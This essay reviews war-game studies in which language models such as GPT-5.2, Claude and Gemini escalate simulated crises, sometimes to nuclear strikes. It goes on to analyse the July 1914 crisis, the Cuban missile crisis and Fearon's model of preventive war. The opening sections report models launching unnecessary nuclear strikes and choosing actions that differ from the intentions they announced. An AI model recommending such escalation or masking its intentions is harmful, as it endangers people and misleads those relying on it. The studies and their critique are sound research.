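Researchers can easily run language models through the same game hundreds of times, and the models write down reasons for their moves. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) describes an early war game of this kind by Rivera and colleagues (2024), who tested five models. In each simulation, eight "nation agents" interacted for 14 simulated days, choosing from 27 actions that ranged from negotiating to starting a conflict. Some simulations began in peace, others with an invasion or a cyberattack. All five models escalated at first, none de-escalated over the course of a simulation, and their decisions followed no predictable pattern.

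According to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026), peaceful actions in Rivera's simulations were more common than escalation, and violent or nuclear actions were rare. The language models tested are also several generations old now.

Chupilkin (2026), in *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs*, used a much simpler game and newer models: OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5 Mini, Anthropic's Sonnet and Google's Gemini. In each round, every player either attacks or does nothing, and the first attack ends the game. The prompt ranks the outcomes as in a prisoner's dilemma. Chupilkin changed one feature of the basic game at a time and ran each version 80 times.

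| Version of the game | Games that ended in war |
|---|---|
| Two players, length unknown | 65% |
| Two players who can send public messages, length unknown | 42.5% |
| Three players, length unknown | 81.3% |
| Two players who know there are ten rounds | 100% |

Only one side attacked in about half of the basic game's wars, and nearly all of the wars began in the first round, before either side had done anything to provoke the other. Some models gave precaution as a reason, arguing that it was safer to attack first. But the prompt also described attacking a peaceful rival as the best result available. No version of the game made the rival harmless, so we can't tell how many attacks were precautionary and how many were attempts to get that best result.

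Still, 35 per cent of the basic games ended without an attack, although both players could strike in every round and the payoffs favoured striking. The models that did not strike often reasoned, as Jervis does about repeated games, that the game might go on and that cooperation was worth preserving.

That reason to hold back disappears when the players know which round is the last. In the tenth round, attacking is the better move because there are no later rounds to protect. Both players can foresee this in the ninth round, so they have no reason to hold back then either, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. The models wrote out this argument, though on average they waited 1.7 rounds before acting on it. Chupilkin changed only what the players knew, since the game had always stopped after ten rounds.

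Messages reduced the number of wars even though they were not binding. The models used them to announce intentions, propose informal rules and remind each other of past restraint, and sometimes to declare that they meant to dominate. With messages, fewer games ended with both sides attacking at once, and in most of the remaining wars one side attacked a rival that was holding back.

### Nuclear crises

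*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) used a far richer setting, in which GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two nuclear powers loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each pair of models met six times and each model played a copy of itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. On every turn, both sides assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's next move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The 30 options ranged from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and population centres. Neither side saw the other's choice until both had chosen.

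In 95 per cent of the models' games, at least one side reached the level of a limited nuclear strike, and in 76 per cent at least one side threatened strategic nuclear attack.

| Share of each model's games in which it reached: | Limited nuclear strike or above | Strategic nuclear threat or above | All-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
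| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

Payne labels the left-hand column nuclear use, but it appears to count every choice from a limited strike upwards, including two options that are threats against cities. A game might therefore count as nuclear use even if nobody fired a nuclear weapon.

All-out war happened three times, and a model deliberately chose it only once. In the other two, GPT-5.2 had chosen lesser actions, a final warning and a set of tactical strikes, and a rule that simulates accidents turned them into all-out war. Under that rule, any nuclear-level action has a 5 to 15 per cent chance of coming out one to three steps more severe than the player chose, and the opponent isn't told that it was an accident. At least one such accident occurred in 86 per cent of games. The danger here was the one Schelling had examined in 1958, that one side will take the other's mistake for a deliberate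 act.

Payne was struck that no model chose any of the eight options involving a concession. The lowest level any model chose was a return to the positions before the crisis, which made up 6.9 per cent of choices. Payne suggests that training may make capitulation hard to learn, or that the models treat every concession as ruinous to their reputation.

A simpler explanation is the scoring. Whichever side chose the more severe action gained territory, and a large enough lead won the game. Threats of strategic attack counted for much less until one side had used nuclear weapons, so the rules also rewarded crossing that line. Nuclear combat wore down both sides' forces, but neither side lost points for deaths. A real leader who used nuclear weapons to hold a province would not normally consider the result a win.

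### Deadlines and windows

GPT-5.2 escalated far more often in games with a deadline. Without a deadline, it reached the level of a limited nuclear strike 17 per cent of the time and lost every game against another model. With a deadline, it reached that level every time and won 75 per cent of its games. The average severity of the other two models' actions hardly changed.

GPT-5.2 was behind on the last turn of a contest over mineral deposits. It wrote that nuclear use was extremely dangerous, "but the alternative is certain strategic defeat", then chose a limited nuclear strike and won. It had been about to lose only a mining concession, but the prompt said that whoever held more territory on turn 15 would take everything, and it described losing as technological obsolescence. The prompt therefore set GPT-5.2's level of commitment, in the sense of how much it had at stake.

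The deadline may not explain the whole difference, because Payne used different stories for games with and without one. The games without a deadline were about alliances and rising powers. Those with one included a coming nuclear attack and the overthrow of the player's government, which might have led to escalation anyway. Payne acknowledges that the design can't fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the story. Chupilkin's experiment isolates the deadline's effect better because it changed only the players' knowledge of when the game would end.

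One of Payne's scenarios is about a first strike. The prompt tells the player that the enemy is preparing a massive nuclear attack, that the "side that hesitates faces total annihilation," and that failing to act preemptively means certain destruction. A player who took the prompt literally would have no choice but to strike first.

The models still acted differently. Gemini, playing against GPT-5.2, launched all-out war on the fourth turn. It wrote that "the window for preemptive action is closing", nearly repeating the prompt's wording, though it also cited three consecutive final nuclear warnings from its opponent. Claude, playing against Gemini, wrote that its intelligence reports were only moderately reliable and that acting on them might cause the war it was trying to prevent. It opened by returning its forces to their starting positions, escalated later and won. Claude questioned how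 certain the attack was, which is the first of the two quantities in RAND's account of the decision to strike.

Stated reasons can mislead in the other direction too. In every game about a rising power, the models argued that they had to act before the balance shifted, but they had read in their instructions that the opportunity might not come again. Payne counts their arguments as strong support for theories of preventive war. The games show that the models understood the case for preventive war, but don't show whether they would have come up with it unprompted.

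The alliance scenario is better evidence on whether the ability to strike is enough to cause a strike. All the players had nuclear weapons and faced the same pressure in the same story, but the crises differed greatly depending on who was playing. Claude against Gemini reached strategic nuclear threats in a 16-turn game. GPT-5.2 against Claude reached a nuclear attack on a homeland military base. Two copies of GPT-5.2 played the full 40 turns without going beyond a statement that nuclear weapons were under consideration, although one of them was slowly losing ground throughout.

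### One model, three different answers

*Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) uses a scenario in which fear plays no part. A model advises a nuclear-armed country whose rival has no nuclear weapons and cannot retaliate. Nine rounds of rising tension have already happened, and the model makes only the final move. Launching guarantees victory. The prompt presents the scenario as an academic game in which the leadership expects to win. Touchent tested nine models in three situations, 30 times each.

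When the country was already winning and had no need to launch, GPT-5.2 and models from Mistral, Qwen and DeepSeek launched in every English-language run. Claude Opus 4.6 never launched in that situation, although it launched in 90 per cent of runs when the country was losing. People in the laboratory mostly attacked opponents who could hurt them, whereas several of these models destroyed an opponent who couldn't. But the people had not been told to win, and several models refuse to answer when asked directly whether to launch.

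Small changes to the prompt's wording had large effects, even though the strategic position was identical each time. Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40 per cent of the runs in which it was already winning. When Touchent added an instruction for the model to reason only in English, the figure rose to 93 per cent. With an instruction to reason in Japanese instead, and the prompt still in English, it was 37 per cent.

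Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, got much calmer results from multiple-choice questions. They asked eight models, including GPT-5.2, what a country should do in 76 crisis scenarios, with options from no escalation to nuclear use. Every model recommended using nuclear weapons in fewer than 2 per cent of its answers. Threats were more common, at 8 to 22 per cent. The researchers also tried adding sentences that said the country's survival was at stake and raised a strategic nuclear strike as a possible response. This significantly increased the share of nuclear answers for only three models, by 4 to 8 percentage points.

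GPT-5.2 launched every time in Touchent's English version of the unnecessary strike, reached the level of a limited nuclear strike in 64 per cent of its games with Payne, and almost never recommended nuclear use to Jensen and colleagues. Part of the gap comes from how the results are counted, since one of Payne's games contains about 30 choices between the two sides and a single severe choice is enough to count the whole game as nuclear. Most of the rest probably comes from the model's task. In Touchent's and Payne's studies it was playing to win a game that rewarded escalation, while in Jensen's it was giving advice with no score. These results don't establish how GPT-5.2 would behave in a real defence ministry.

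The models' answers also vary from run to run. Jensen and colleagues asked every question five times, and all five answers agreed for only 43 per cent of the crisis prompts. For 24 per cent, the same model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. Payne's tournament had 21 games spread over seven scenarios, so it could well have produced different winners if he had run it again.

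The options on offer also affect what players choose. Jensen and colleagues repeated a sample of their questions with "None of the above" as an extra option. In the crisis scenarios, the models chose it in 19 per cent of answers. In the arms-control questions, where the original choice was to cooperate or not, they chose it in 14 of 24 answers, and all 14 proposed cooperating on certain conditions. A game that offers only attack or restraint leaves out such proposals, so a strike in that game can't show that a real government would have had no alternative.

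## July 1914 and October 1962

In a real crisis, unlike in an experiment, leaders can make proposals that aren't on a prepared list. They may also find that a decision made years earlier has removed an option they now want. Both happened in July 1914, when a quarrel between Austria-Hungary and Serbia turned into a general European war within two weeks, and in October 1962, when the United States discovered Soviet nuclear missiles in Cuba and the two countries settled the matter without a war.

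In 1914 Germany was allied with Austria-Hungary, and France with Russia. Britain was on friendly terms with France and Russia, and the three were known as the Entente, but Britain had not promised to fight. Each continental army depended on mobilization, which meant calling up reservists and sending them to the frontier by train. This multiplied an army's strength in about two weeks, so generals feared mobilizing after the enemy.

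### From Sarajevo to Belgium

On 28 June 1914 a young Bosnian Serb shot Archduke Franz Ferdinand, the heir to the Austro-Hungarian throne, in Sarajevo. Austrian leaders blamed Serbia and wanted to crush it, but they needed German protection in case Russia defended the Serbs. On 5 and 6 July Kaiser Wilhelm II and his chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, promised to support whatever Austria decided, a promise historians call the "blank cheque". They could have backed only limited demands but chose not to, partly because they feared losing their one dependable ally and partly because they expected Russia to give way. In *New Light on 1914?* (Jervis, Trachtenberg and colleagues, 2017), a debate among historians and political scientists, Marc Trachtenberg cites a Bavarian diplomat's report of 18 July that a senior official in Berlin was counting on Russia to be bluffing.

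On 23 July Austria gave Serbia 48 hours to accept harsh demands, and Serbia accepted most of them. When the Kaiser read the reply on 28 July, he thought it removed every reason for war. He suggested that the Austrians occupy Belgrade as a guarantee and negotiate from there. Austria declared war on Serbia the same day. *The Cult of the Offensive* (Van Evera, 1984) quotes a German diplomat who explained that the declaration was meant to forestall mediation. Germany and Austria hoped to finish with Serbia before anyone could interfere. Van Evera thinks this haste also deprived the Germans of an early warning that the other powers would fight.

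Russia had already begun to prepare on 24 and 25 July, when its ministers decided to stand by Serbia even if it meant war and the army secretly started the measures that precede mobilization. The ministers could have waited to see what Austria did. But in 1912 Austria had mobilized in the border province of Galicia without Russian intelligence noticing, and the Russian command was determined not to let that happen again. The foreign minister, Sergei Sazonov, also feared that Bulgaria would fall after Serbia and that Russia's enemies would then reach the Black Sea.

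Russia announced a mobilization against Austria alone, which would have sent a warning without threatening Germany directly. The generals told Sazonov that they had no plan for this and that improvising one would disrupt the railways and prevent a later mobilization against Germany. The Tsar ordered general mobilization on 29 July, cancelled it that night after a telegram from the Kaiser, and ordered it again the next day. Van Evera suspects that the generals exaggerated the difficulty of a partial mobilization. They considered it dangerous, so they had a motive not to prepare a plan that the civilians might use.

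The Germans wavered too. On 29 July Bethmann learned of the Russian mobilization against Austria, and the British foreign secretary, Sir Edward Grey, warned that Britain would probably join a continental war. Grey also said that mediation could win Austria real satisfaction from Serbia. At three in the morning on 30 July, Bethmann told the Austrians to accept a negotiated settlement and wrote that Germany would not let Vienna drag it into "a world conflagration". Later that day Helmuth von Moltke, the chief of the German general staff, urged the Austrians to mobilize because every hour of delay helped Russia. Austria ordered general mobilization on 31 July.

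Firm news of Russia's general mobilization reached Berlin just before noon on 31 July. Germany could have mobilized and waited behind its own frontiers, but its leaders would not, because their war plan required them to attack at once. They gave Russia twelve hours to stop mobilizing, declared war on Russia on 1 August and on France on 3 August, and invaded Belgium on 4 August, which brought Britain into the war.

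The plan, drawn up by the former chief of staff Alfred von Schlieffen, assumed that France would join any war between Germany and Russia. Most of the German army would march through Belgium, defeat France within weeks and then turn on Russia, which needed longer to mobilize. The march depended on the railway junction at Liège, and Moltke believed he could take it intact only by surprise, before the Belgians had prepared its defences. Special units therefore had to cross the border as soon as mobilization began. Van Evera writes that the planners kept this so secret that Bethmann, and possibly even the Kaiser, did not know.

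On 1 August a mistaken report from London suggested that Britain would stay neutral if Germany left France alone. The Kaiser was overjoyed and, in HistoryNet's account, told Moltke to march the whole army east against Russia. "Your Majesty, it cannot be done," Moltke replied. He said the arrangements had taken a year to complete and the army would arrive as a disorganized mob without supplies. Barbara Tuchman's *The Guns of August* (1962), as quoted by Chicago Boyz (2018), describes a schedule of 11,000 trains. The Kaiser answered bitterly that Moltke's uncle, who had commanded the Prussian armies against France in 1870, would have given a different answer. The Kaiser held his troops back from Luxembourg until a telegram from King George V cleared up the misunderstanding, then told Moltke to do as he liked.

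Moltke was right that an army can't safely reverse its deployment overnight. But his staff had kept a plan for an eastern deployment up to date until Moltke himself dropped it in 1913. Tuchman adds that the head of the German railway division was so insulted by Moltke's claim that he later wrote a book to prove he could have moved four of the seven armies east in two weeks. The western plan restricted the Kaiser on 1 August, though less than Moltke said. Germany was about to fight Russia either way, so the plan determined only how far the war would spread.

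### Timetables and the cult of the offensive

The historian A. J. P. Taylor made the best-known case that the powers were forced into war in 1914 in *War by Timetable* (1969). He argued that they had relied on their mobilization plans to deter each other, and that once deterrence failed, the railway schedules left the politicians no time to decide. Tuchman had made much the same argument seven years earlier, describing rulers who tried to back away while "the pull of military schedules" dragged them forward.

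Van Evera blames the tight schedules on a "cult of the offensive", the widespread belief that attackers had the advantage. Jervis also thinks this belief misled governments before 1914. Some of the arguments for it were very bad. The French general Ferdinand Foch claimed to prove by arithmetic that faster-firing guns help the attacker. If 2,000 men attack 1,000 and everyone fires once a minute, the attackers fire 1,000 more bullets a minute than the defenders. If everyone fires ten times a minute, the difference is 10,000. Foch ignored that the defenders would be lying behind cover while the attackers crossed open ground.

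If a small lead can decide a war, even a day's delay matters. Joseph Joffre, the French chief of staff, told the cabinet that France would lose ten to twelve miles of territory for each day it delayed calling up reservists. French and Russian leaders also thought that Germany could mobilize in secret for a while. Sazonov apparently believed that Russia could do the same, and his ministry was stunned when the German ambassador arrived with one of the red mobilization posters. Governments with these beliefs had a reason to move first even if they preferred peace.

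But moving first gained them very little. Van Evera calculates that governments detected most of each other's secret measures within about 6 to 18 hours and responded in a day or two, which left the first mover a lead of two to four days at most. Some generals may not have thought even that lead mattered much. Erich von Falkenhayn, the Prussian war minister, seemed at one point willing to let Russia mobilize two or three days ahead, since Germany would still finish sooner, though at other times he argued for going first. Van Evera concludes that the war was preemptive only "in some modest measure".

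Van Evera finds stronger evidence of preventive motives. Russia had begun a programme to enlarge its peacetime army by 40 per cent and was building railways towards the German border. The German foreign secretary, Gottlieb von Jagow, later recalled Moltke telling him in May 1914 that Russia would finish arming in two or three years, that Germany could still win if it fought before then, and that Jagow should therefore try to provoke a war soon. Bethmann admitted during the war that "in a certain sense it was a preventive war". Van Evera argues that Germany's fear of Russian growth also came from the cult of the offensive, because a bigger Russian army could destroy Germany only if conquest was easy.

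On this account, the leaders reasoned correctly from a false belief. Van Evera calls Schlieffen's plan prudent for the world the Germans imagined. They could have known better, because the American Civil War, the Boer War and the Russo-Japanese War had shown what modern firearms did to attackers. Jack Snyder, whose research on the war plans Van Evera uses, traced the belief partly to the general staffs' interests, since an army that expects to attack can claim more money, prestige and independence. The officers who told politicians in July that there was no alternative had themselves chosen, over the preceding years, which plans to prepare.

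### The case for choice

In the 1960s the German historian Fritz Fischer argued that Germany bore most of the responsibility for the war. He believed that its leaders wanted to fight before Russia became too strong, and that in the last days of July they were only waiting for Russia to mobilize first, so that the German public would believe Germany was defending itself.

Trachtenberg rejects this account and is also sceptical of Taylor's. He thinks Fischer overlooks how much the Germans were reacting to Russia's secret preparations. Moltke's memorandum to the chancellor, published in translation as *The Army Intervenes in the Crisis* (Moltke, 1914), warned that Germany's position was getting worse every day as its opponents prepared. Trachtenberg also finds people in Paris who welcomed the war. General de Castelnau, the second-ranking French officer, wrote on 30 July that strategically France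 would never find a better occasion. On 6 August, after the war had begun, the French president, Raymond Poincaré, feared that the Germans might agree to let the Americans mediate, because an early peace would leave Germany as strong as before.

Trachtenberg points out that military preparations prompted negotiations before they cut them short. The Germans assumed Russia was bluffing until it mobilized against Austria, and Bethmann told Vienna to settle only after that. But the same preparations could persuade Berlin that Russia was so hostile that it would be better to fight at once. Trachtenberg is astonished by how little thought any government gave to the terms of a settlement, which would have had to satisfy Austria and still leave Serbia independent. Railway schedules can't explain that failure, because the governments had nearly four weeks between the assassination and the ultimatum.

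Two colleagues think Trachtenberg makes the rivals look too much alike. Dale Copeland argues that France and Russia mobilized because they expected war within days, whereas Germany preferred a continental war to a limited punishment of Serbia. Stephen Schuker objects that Germany had no intelligence showing that a rearmed Russia would attack it. In his introduction to the debate, Jervis replies that the German fear does not seem unreasonable. But even if Germany had reason to fear what Russia could do by 1917, it did not have to go to war in 1914. Niall Ferguson, whom Trachtenberg cites, estimates that Germany was spending only 3.5 per cent of its national income on defence and could have afforded more, but domestic politics prevented it.

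Van Evera suggests that German leaders preferred a war against France and Russia to the status quo, but preferred the status quo to a war that included Britain. If so, attacking was not a dominant strategy for them, because their best choice depended on whether they expected Britain to fight. Bethmann's change of course on the night of 29–30 July fits this, but he had heard of both the British warning and the Russian mobilization, and historians disagree about which one changed his mind.

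Lieber (2007), in *The New History of World War I*, denies that fear of being struck first played any part. He argues from newer evidence that German leaders provoked the war to dominate Europe, had no bold blueprint for a quick victory, and expected a long and bloody struggle. That would undermine the "cult of the offensive" theory, in which leaders expected short wars. Snyder defended the older interpretation in *Defensive Realism and the "New" History of World War I* (Snyder and Lieber, 2008). He gets some support from a report, cited by Van Evera, in which a Bavarian envoy in Berlin said the general staff expected to beat France within four weeks. The two accounts may be compatible, since generals who dread a long war have good reason to gamble on a fast opening.

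Herwig (2011), in *"Military Doomsday Machine"?*, agrees with Lieber that the decision makers recognized the hazards, and argues that a small group of men in each capital chose war deliberately. Jack Levy takes a position between choice and compulsion. Looking back on his article *Preferences, Constraints, and Choices in July 1914* (1990–91), he writes that the alliances, the leaders' interests and their domestic problems already made war probable when the archduke died. Leaders had some room to manoeuvre, but not much, and less as the crisis went on.

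Germany had a choice in July 1914, but its options narrowed as the crisis went on. On 5 July it could have withheld the "blank cheque", its promise of unconditional support for Austria-Hungary, without losing much. By 31 July Russia was mobilizing, and Germany's only war plan required it to invade a neutral country at once. Germany's own leaders had largely created this situation. They may not have seen it that way, because leaders tended to exaggerate the constraints on themselves and the freedom of everyone else, as Lebow (2014) argues in *What can international relations theory learn from the origins of World War I?*

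### Giving up options on purpose

In *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling argued that a bargainer can gain by giving up options, because the other side must then decide whether there will be a collision. In the game of chicken, each side gets 3 if both hold back. If A visibly makes it impossible for itself to hold back, B can get 2 by holding back or 1 by striking, so B holds back and A gets 4. A driver in a real game of chicken could do the same by throwing his steering wheel out of the window.

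The trick works only if B sees it in time, is still free to yield, and believes that yielding will end the danger. If both drivers throw their steering wheels away at the same moment, they crash. In *Arms and Influence* (1966), Schelling added that if a state can't credibly threaten to start a disastrous war, it can still take steps that might lead to one by accident. A crisis then becomes a "competition in risk taking", which is how Trachtenberg describes the Russian preparations of late July.

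Most of the commitments of 1914 failed these tests. Germany had bound itself to attack as soon as it mobilized, which might have been a powerful deterrent if the Russians had understood it. On 29 July the Germans warned that they would mobilize if Russia did, but they kept their plan to attack Liège secret. According to Mental Floss' *France Mobilizes, Germany Declares War on Russia*, the Tsar seems to have thought that Germany could mobilize without going to war. The plan therefore limited Germany's options but did not make the Russians any more cautious.

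The blank cheque let Austria decide whether Germany would have to fight, and by the time Bethmann wanted to take back that decision, Austria had already declared war. Austria meant its declaration to make Russia choose between a wider war and giving way, but Russia had committed itself to Serbia three days earlier. Grey, by contrast, had kept Britain uncommitted, so the Germans could hope for British neutrality until 29 July. The Italian historian Luigi Albertini, whom Trachtenberg quotes, praised the skill of Grey's last offers but regretted that Grey had not made them six or seven days sooner. An earlier promise to fight might have restrained Germany, but Grey avoided giving one partly because it might also have made France and Russia bolder.

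### Why Kennedy first wanted an air strike

Kennedy also publicly committed himself too late to deter the Soviets. In the summer of 1962, Republicans accused him of ignoring a Soviet military build-up in Cuba. On 4 September he said he had no evidence of offensive missiles there and that "the gravest issues would arise" if any appeared, and nine days later he promised to do whatever American security required. His adviser Theodore Sorensen later said the president had drawn the line where he thought the Soviets would never cross it. But the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, had decided in May to send the missiles, and his ships were already carrying them across the Atlantic.

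An American spy plane photographed the missile sites on 14 October. On 16 October Kennedy told his advisers that he should have said the month before that the United States didn't care. He had said the opposite, and he thought doing nothing would now invite worse challenges. His defence secretary, Robert McNamara, believed the missiles did not change the military balance at all, although the Joint Chiefs of Staff disagreed. Much of the pressure on Kennedy to act, then, came from his own warnings and from what allies, rivals and voters would conclude if he didn't act on them.

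At that first meeting nearly everyone leaned towards an air strike, and Kennedy said they would certainly take out the missiles. Surprise seemed essential, because a warning would give the Soviets time to hide the missiles or make a threat of their own. McNamara argued that any strike had to come before the missiles were ready to fire, since a surviving crew might otherwise launch one at an American city.

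The strike looked less attractive the longer Kennedy and his advisers examined it. The military wanted to hit airfields and air defences as well as the missile sites, and an invasion would probably have to follow. The strike would also kill Soviet soldiers, and Khrushchev might answer by attacking West Berlin. Kennedy's brother Robert, the attorney general, compared a surprise attack on a small country to Pearl Harbor. On 21 October the general who would have commanded the strike told the president that even a successful one would leave some missiles intact.

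### The quarantine

On 22 October Kennedy announced a naval blockade of further weapons shipments to Cuba. He called it a "quarantine", because a blockade is legally an act of war. It could not remove the missiles already in Cuba, but if it failed Kennedy could still order an air strike, which would be irreversible. It also left the next move to Khrushchev, as Schelling would have advised, and a Soviet captain could turn his ship round without anyone dying. When the quarantine took effect on 24 October, the ships carrying missiles had already stopped or turned back. The navy let a tanker through the next day.

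Kennedy had kept the discovery secret for six days. Robert Kennedy wrote in *Thirteen Days*, his memoir of the crisis, that if the president and his advisers had had to decide within twenty-four hours, they would have chosen a far riskier course. In 1914, Germany gave Russia only twelve hours to answer its ultimatum. He also wrote that the president had recently read Barbara Tuchman's *The Guns of August* and did not want anyone to write a similar book about him. Tuchman's explanation of 1914, which Trachtenberg and others now doubt, may have helped to keep the peace in 1962.

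The deadline that had seemed to require an immediate strike passed without disaster. By 27 October the CIA judged that most of the medium-range missiles were ready to fire, the situation McNamara had wanted to prevent, but nobody fired them. A missile crew under attack might have fired, but the crews had no reason to do so while the Americans held off, and Khrushchev knew that the United States could answer with an overwhelming nuclear attack. The United States did lose its chance to strike before the missiles were ready, but that did not leave it facing defeat.

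### The trade over Turkey

On 26 October Khrushchev offered in a private letter to withdraw the missiles if the United States promised not to invade Cuba. The next morning he publicly demanded that the Americans also remove their fifteen ageing Jupiter nuclear missiles from Turkey, which borders the Soviet Union. A week earlier, Adlai Stevenson, the American ambassador to the United Nations, had suggested giving them up, and his colleagues had treated the idea as weakness. Most of Kennedy's advisers still opposed a trade because they thought Turkey and the other NATO allies would feel betrayed. Kennedy told his advisers that most people would consider the trade fair.

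That evening President Kennedy sent his brother Robert to the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin. Robert Kennedy repeated the promise not to invade and said the Jupiters would be gone in four or five months, provided the Soviets never presented this as part of a bargain. He also said the president needed an answer the next day. According to Dobrynin, he added that some generals were eager for a fight. On 28 October Khrushchev announced over the radio that he was withdrawing the missiles. The last Jupiters left Turkey the following April, and American officials denied for years that there had been a deal.

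Secrecy allowed Kennedy to make a concession without appearing to break his word to the allies or the American public. Khrushchev could tell his colleagues that he had saved Cuba and got something in return, though he may not have needed the concession. The historians Aleksandr Fursenko and Timothy Naftali, who worked with Soviet records, found that he was already persuading his colleagues to withdraw when Dobrynin's report arrived. The secrecy also misled many Americans, who believed for a quarter of a century that firmness alone had won.

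Kennedy's warnings had committed him to getting the missiles out, but not to a particular method, so he could switch from an air strike to a quarantine and then to a trade without abandoning his public position. Moltke's plan, by contrast, fixed the enemy, the route and the date. Kennedy also had more freedom than he let the Soviets see. On 27 October, while his brother was telling Dobrynin that time and patience were running out, the president prepared for the United Nations to propose the Turkish trade in public, so that he could accept it if the private offer failed. His secretary of state, Dean Rusk, revealed this in 1987. We can't know whether Kennedy would have used the plan.

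### What Washington didn't know

By 27 October both leaders wanted a settlement, but subordinates still nearly started a war. Soviet officers in Cuba shot down an American spy plane and killed its pilot without asking Moscow. Kennedy's advisers had agreed to bomb any missile site that shot down an American plane, but he refused to give the order. Another American plane strayed over Siberia the same day. In the Atlantic, the US Navy dropped practice depth charges to force a Soviet submarine to the surface, not knowing that it carried a nuclear torpedo. Accounts differ on how close its captain came to firing it.

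The Americans had also misjudged what an invasion force would face in Cuba. Besides the missiles the Americans had photographed, Soviet troops had short-range nuclear weapons for fighting on the island. The National Security Archive, which publishes declassified documents, counts 98 warheads for these weapons: 80 for coastal cruise missiles, 12 for Luna artillery rockets and six for bombers. According to the archive's *The Soviet Cuban Missile Crisis* (2012), the Soviets would have used the cruise missiles and rockets against an American landing.

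McNamara learned about these weapons thirty years later, from a Soviet general's statement at the time of a conference in Havana. The Los Angeles Times (1992) reported that some intelligence about them had existed during the crisis, but McNamara and other American veterans said they had not known. An invasion would therefore have been much more dangerous than the advisers who favoured it in October 1962 realized. Kennedy was right to hold off, though he did not know about the weapons, which were the best reason not to invade.

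Like the German plan for Liège, the weapons had the defect of being secret. They might have deterred an invasion if the Americans had known about them, but as it was, they could only have made one worse. Moscow drafted an order letting the local commander use them if he lost contact with Moscow, but never signed it, and on 27 October it forbade their use without permission. In recollections posted by the National Security Archive (2022), the officer in charge of the warheads later wrote that "only madmen could unleash a war" with them. It is uncertain whether Moscow's order or one officer's good sense would have stopped Soviet troops from firing them during an invasion.

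Khrushchev's promise on 28 October covered only the weapons the Americans called offensive. The Soviets meant to leave the short-range weapons with the Cubans, according to the Carnegie Corporation, until the Soviet deputy premier, Anastas Mikoyan, told Fidel Castro's government on 22 November that they had to go. Kennedy had lifted the quarantine two days earlier, believing the Soviets had kept their side of the bargain. The warheads left Cuba by ship on 1 December, and American intelligence did not know what was on board.

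## The United States and the Soviet and Chinese bombs, 1945–1964

For four years after August 1945, only the United States had atomic bombs. American officials expected the Soviet Union to build its own, and some wanted to attack before it did, much as Moltke had wanted to fight Russia before it finished rearming. In 1963 and 1964 officials again considered attacking first, on a smaller scale, because China was close to testing its first bomb. They discussed both attacks seriously, but no president ordered either.

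### Why a declining power might attack

A preventive strike can make sense even when neither side is mistaken about the other. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, the political scientist James Fearon (1995) described two governments that understand each other perfectly and would both rather avoid the damage of war. They may still fight if one is getting stronger. The rising side would gladly make concessions to avoid an attack while it is weak, but much of what it can offer is a promise to behave well later, and once it is strong it will have no reason to keep that promise.

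Suppose two states dispute something worth 100 this year and 100 next year. A war now settles both years, so the winner gets 200. The declining side has a 0.7 chance of winning now but only a 0.3 chance next year, and each side loses 10 by fighting. Fighting now is therefore worth 0.7 × 200 − 10 = 130 to the declining side.

If the declining side waits, a war next year will be worth only 0.3 × 100 − 10 = 20 to it. Its rival can then offer it 20, keep the other 80, and expect it to accept. Even if the rival gives up everything this year, peace is worth at most 100 + 20 = 120 to the declining side, so it attacks.

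Both sides lose by this. The war is worth 0.3 × 200 − 10 = 50 to the rising side, which would do better to hand over everything this year and 40 next year. That would leave the declining side with 140 and the rising side with 60. But when next year comes, nobody can make the rising side hand over more than 20. This is the commitment problem, and it disappears if the numbers change:

| | War now | Peace this year, at most | Peace next year | Peace in total, at most |
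|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 130 | 100 | 20 | 120 |
| Later chance of winning is 0.5 | 130 | 100 | 40 | 140 |
| War costs each side 50 | 90 | 100 | 0 | 100 |

In the second row the decline is slower, so the rising side can offer enough to prevent a war. In the third, the declining side will be too weak next year to get anything, but war would do so much damage that one good year of peace is still better than fighting.

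The example also assumes that the rising side can make a take-it-or-leave-it demand next year. If the declining side could make the demand instead, it could keep 40, because a war would be worth only 60 to its rival. Peace could then be worth 140 to the declining side, and it would not need to attack.

Fearon's own model runs indefinitely. Let *p*₁ be the rising side's chance of winning now, *p*₂ its chance from next year on, *δ* the value of next year's prize compared with this year's, and *c* the declining side's cost of war, with the prize worth 1 a year. The declining side attacks if *δp*₂ − *p*₁ is greater than *c*(1 − *δ*)². If the rising side's chance goes from 0.3 to 0.7, *δ* is 0.9, and war costs two years' worth of the prize, the left-hand side is 0.33 and the right-hand side is only 0.02. Governments that care a lot about the future are therefore more likely to attack, since they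 bear the cost of war once and expect to hold the prize for good.

On this account, the declining state attacks because it dreads the peace it will have to accept, not because it expects an attack later. In *War as a Commitment Problem*, Powell (2006) traces preemptive attacks to the same source, a large and rapid shift in power. He adds that a state may fight for a separate reason, that deterring a rival forever would cost more than a war to get rid of it.

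Fearon's logic is the best theoretical argument that a peaceful government could be forced to strike first. But it takes the coming shift in power as given, while a real government has to estimate how far it will decline and may be able to limit the decline.

### The monopoly

American advocates of preventive war rarely reasoned so carefully. General Leslie Groves, who had run the wartime bomb project, wrote in early 1946 that if the United States were truly realistic, it would destroy any untrustworthy country's capacity to make atomic weapons. The philosopher Bertrand Russell wanted the West to threaten the Soviet Union with war unless it accepted international control of atomic energy. The United States had proposed such control in 1946, but the Soviet Union refused the terms.

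The American advantage was smaller than it looked. The United States had about a dozen bombs in the middle of 1947 and about fifty a year later. The Joint Chiefs of Staff set up a committee to assess what an atomic air offensive could achieve. According to the historian David Holloway, the committee reported in May 1949 that attacking seventy Soviet cities would not defeat the Soviet Union. Meanwhile, the Soviet army could have marched into Western Europe.

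The 0.7 in the example had no counterpart in the years when only the United States had the bomb. An attack could have killed millions of people and still left the Americans with a long war. In August 1949 the Soviet Union tested its own bomb, well before most American officials expected.

### NSC 68
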